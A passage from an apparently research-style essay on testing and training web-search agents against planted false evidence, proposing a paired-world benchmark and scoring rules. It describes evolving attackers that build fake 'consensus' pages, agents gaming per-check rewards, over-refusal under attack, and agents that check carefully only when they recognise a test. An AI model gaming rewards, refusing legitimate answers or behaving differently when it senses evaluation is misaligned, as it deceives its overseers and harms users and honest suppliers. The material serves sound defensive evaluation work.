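$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q) .$$

The agent does best by stating *q*. The remaining penalty, $q(1-q)$, comes from its uncertainty, and the agent can reduce it only by finding better evidence.

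That lets us calculate how much a check is worth. After three pages agree, if planting is behind 5% of false claims, *q* is 78% and the remaining penalty is 0.171. Reading a fourth page would lower the penalty by 0.003 on average. Searching the issuer's genuine register, with the same error rates as before, would lower it by 0.136. If each check adds a penalty of 0.01, searching the register is worthwhile but reading another page isn't.

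Rewarding the agent for every check would be worse, since it could earn the reward by running pointless searches. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that rewards for intermediate steps can improve search agents, but that both the choice of signal and the step that gets the credit affect training.

The agent also needs a way to say that it doesn't know. Give a right answer one point, charge λ for a wrong one, and let an abstention score zero. An agent with probability *p* of being right gains by answering only if

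$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0, \quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} .$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is always worthwhile. EchoSpec set the penalty, λ, at 0.1, which made an answer worth giving if it had more than a 9% chance of being right. That threshold is far too low for buying medical gloves, and a clinic that wanted 95% certainty would need a λ of 19. A verdict of "false" must also count as an answer, or the agent could use it to abstain without risking a penalty.

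Yang and colleagues found that a common training algorithm can make the size of the penalty, λ, irrelevant. The algorithm compares several attempts at one question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If every attempt is either wrong or an abstention, the division cancels λ, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a huge one. With λ at 0.1, agents soon abstained on 61% to 79% of the questions they could have answered. Removing the division fixed this.

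They also gave a full point for abstaining when they had deleted the evidence, and no points for abstaining when the evidence was available. In the gloves example, "I could not confirm this" should earn credit if the register is offline and the issuer doesn't reply, but not if one search would have settled the question. In a version of EchoSpec without the penalty for wrong answers, the agent resisted echoes about as well but abstained on only 20.6% of the questions with missing evidence.

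### A proposed test with paired worlds

This proposed test combines features that researchers have mostly tried separately. It uses pairs of simulated webs. Both webs in a pair show the same first page of search results, with the same text behind each link: the supplier's website, the trade article, the review and the directory entry. In one web the certificate exists, and in the other the supplier made it up. The agent can find out which web it is in only by checking something else, such as the issuer's register or who owns the directory.

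An agent that judges by the first page alone and accepts the claim with probability *a* is right with probability *a* in the honest world and 1 − *a* in the planted one. Its average score is 50% whatever *a* is, so scoring higher requires further checks. The companies must be fictional, or the agent might know the answer from training. Shah and Ozgur came close to this design by running agents in the same invented worlds with and without a false article. But that article made the first results differ between the two versions, so an agent could have done well just by rejecting the article because of how it read.

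The number of reports and the number of origins have to vary independently, as wording and origins did in Bara's experiment. If every honest world had four origins and every planted one had one, an agent could pass by counting origins, and it would then reject every honest company that sends out a press release.

| World | Reports | Origins | Claim | What further checks reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
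| Separate coverage | 4 | 4 | True | The register has an entry |
| Honest press release | 4 | 1 | True | The register has an entry |
| Planted pages | 4 | 1 | False | The register has no entry |
| Collusion | 4 | 2 | False | No entry, and the distributor earns a commission |
| Fake register | 4 | 1 | False | The supplier's link shows an entry, but the accreditation body lists a different register |
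| Poorly documented | 1 | 1 | True | The issuer confirms by email |
| Unresolvable | 4 | 1 | Either | The register is offline and nobody replies |

The test with the fake register checks whether the agent finds the issuer's address for itself, as auditors must. The test with the poorly documented claim matters because small, honest suppliers often have little written about them, and an agent that demands four sources will reject them.

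Five measurements would show how an agent reached its score:

| Measurement | What to record |
|---|---|
| Wrong acceptance | Share of false claims that the agent accepts |
| False rejection | Share of true claims that it calls false |
| Calibration | Whether about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are true |
| Checks made | Their number and cost, and whether the supplier could have influenced the answers |
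| Action taken | Whether it places the order, declines or asks the clinic |

The action needs its own row because an agent can write "unverified" in its report and place the order anyway. Another useful measure is the share of pairs in which the agent accepts the honest claim and rejects the planted one. An agent that accepts every claim or rejects every claim scores zero, and one that flips a coin for each claim scores 25% on average. A perfect record on invented brands, like Claude Sonnet 4.6's in SearchGEO, would mean much more if it came with a high score on this measure.

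The test needs to be large, because an agent that wrongly accepts no claims in 100 planted worlds could still have a true error rate of 3%.

### Letting the attacker learn

The tricks in a fixed set of planted pages soon become known. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that revises its methods. In a sealed environment, a program inserts forged documents into an agent's search results without changing the stored collection. After each round, a language model compares the runs in which an attack worked with those in which it failed, and rewrites the attack instructions. Up to ten methods are kept. The defending agent receives a description of the methods discovered so far.

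The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent used the forged document as evidence or refused to answer because it couldn't resolve the contradiction. Across five models and three sets of questions, a simple attack that swaps names in real documents succeeded 21% of the time, and a more sophisticated fixed attack succeeded 56% of the time. The evolving attacker succeeded 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the round, and 60% to 65% even when the defenders knew its current methods.

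One of the attacker's methods began as a vague plan to create contradictory histories. Without a human-written template, the attacker revised it into a plan for planted corroboration, in which a web of fake documents would all support one false fact to create a "consensus illusion".

Counting refusals as well as deception changes the results considerably. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 88% of one question set correctly without interference, but 9% in the third round of the evolving attack. It relied on the forged document in only 6% of cases, compared with 55% under the sophisticated fixed attack, so a test that counted only deception would have made it look safer against the evolving attacker. But it refused to answer in 81% of cases. Such refusals would still help a competitor who wanted to keep an honest glove supplier out of the market.

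Most of the damage came in the first round, before the defenders had any description of the attacks. After that, new attack methods regained only 2.4 and 4.7 percentage points on average. The models also differed in how well they used the descriptions. On the same question set, GLM-5.1's accuracy recovered from 30% to 82% and stayed near that level, while Qwen3-Max's went from 20% to 22%.

The paired worlds could use an attacker like this one, with some extra rules:

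1. The attacker sees every search the agent made, every page it opened and the reasons it gave for its decision.
2. The attacker revises the planted pages within a fixed budget, but can't change the real register.
3. The testers copy the new first page into the honest world, so that the two still match.
4. The agent runs again in both worlds, and the testers record all five measurements.

If the agent always checks when domains were registered, the attacker will buy old domains, and the testers can then see whether the agent has any other check. Without the third rule, the agent could learn to distrust whatever the attacker most recently added. The environment has to be sealed so that the false pages don't reach the public web and the agent's emails and orders don't reach real companies.

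Adaptive attackers can also help with training. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained a small web agent in a simulated web where the tasks, the attacker and the agent all developed together. Under attack from a stronger model not used in training, the trained agent completed tasks at a rate 33.6% higher, in relative terms, than the untrained agent. The attacks were prompt injections, where a tester can see the failure directly, such as when the agent clicks a forbidden button. With false evidence, accepting the claim is a failure in one world and correct in its twin, so the trainer has to know which world the agent is in.

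Developers should reserve some kinds of deception for testing and leave them out of training. EchoSpec kept working with two search programs it hadn't trained on, where 29% and 25% of right answers were overturned, and the models of Huang, Liu and colleagues handled new subjects and longer chains of reports. Those tests changed the setting but not the kind of deception. A developer could train on copies, rewrites and citation chains, and save collusion and fake registers for the final test. An agent that did well on the training cases and badly on the reserved ones would have learned to spot particular tricks. The reserved cases stop being a fair test once the developer adjusts the agent to pass them.

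### Learning the wrong signs

One objection to this training is that language models write most of the fakes, so an agent might only learn to recognize a particular model's writing style. That would not help it detect fakes written by a copywriter whom a supplier has hired.

Wan and colleagues proposed a defence that involves no training, and its results fit this worry. An analyst model reads each piece of evidence and adds a note about the intent behind it before the main model sees it. Belief in the false claims fell by 31.8% on average when the notes came from GPT-4.1, which had also written the fakes, but by only 11.0% when they came from Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-5's belief in the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 out of 5 without notes to 3.37 with its own notes and 2.81 with GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 may be a better analyst than Qwen, but that wouldn't explain why its notes also worked better than GPT-5's.

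GPT-5 recognised about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim, which the paper presents as a sign that intent is detectable. But honest evidence also supports its claim, so this result doesn't show that a model can detect intent. Since all the claims tested were false, the results also can't show whether the notes would have made the models doubt true ones.

Developers can't easily do without generated examples. The Tencent researchers found that graders trained on them were 12.6 and 20.2 percentage points more accurate than graders trained on answers a model had produced naturally for the same questions, because the natural answers contained too few difficult cases. To hide which pages they had inserted, the researchers matched the pages to the style of the surrounding ones, placed them at random and inserted the same number whatever the correct grade was.

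Testers can look for leaks simply by training a basic classifier on the text alone. Yang and colleagues did this for their true and false echoes and got scores of 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The text therefore still held some clue to which echoes were true, even though only the answers were supposed to differ. In the paired worlds, testers can ask the agent for a probability after it has read the first page and before it checks anything else. If its answers differ consistently between the honest worlds and the planted ones, something it has seen by then reveals which kind of world it is in.

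That comparison won't show whether an agent distrusts machine-written pages in general, because both worlds contain the same machine-written pages. Testers can check for this by having people write some of the false pages and a language model write some of the true ones. If the agent accepts more false claims when people wrote the pages, or rejects more true claims when a model did, it is judging style. Rejecting true claims for this reason would hurt many honest small firms, which also use language models to write their websites.

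The agent may also learn to recognise the test. A simulated web can have peculiarities, such as companies with no history or a register that always responds instantly. An agent could learn to check carefully whenever it notices them, without intending to cheat. Suppose it recognises 80% of the test cases and wrongly accepts 2% of false claims in those cases, but 30% in the rest. It will wrongly accept 7.6% of false claims in the test overall, but close to 30% when the clinic uses it.

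Testers can estimate this gap by mixing test cases into the agent's ordinary work, adding a few pages to real search results, and comparing how often the agent checks claims there and in the simulation. They can also remove the simulation's peculiarities one at a time, for example by giving the fictional companies a history or making the register slow. If the agent checks less as the simulation becomes more realistic, it was responding to those peculiarities.
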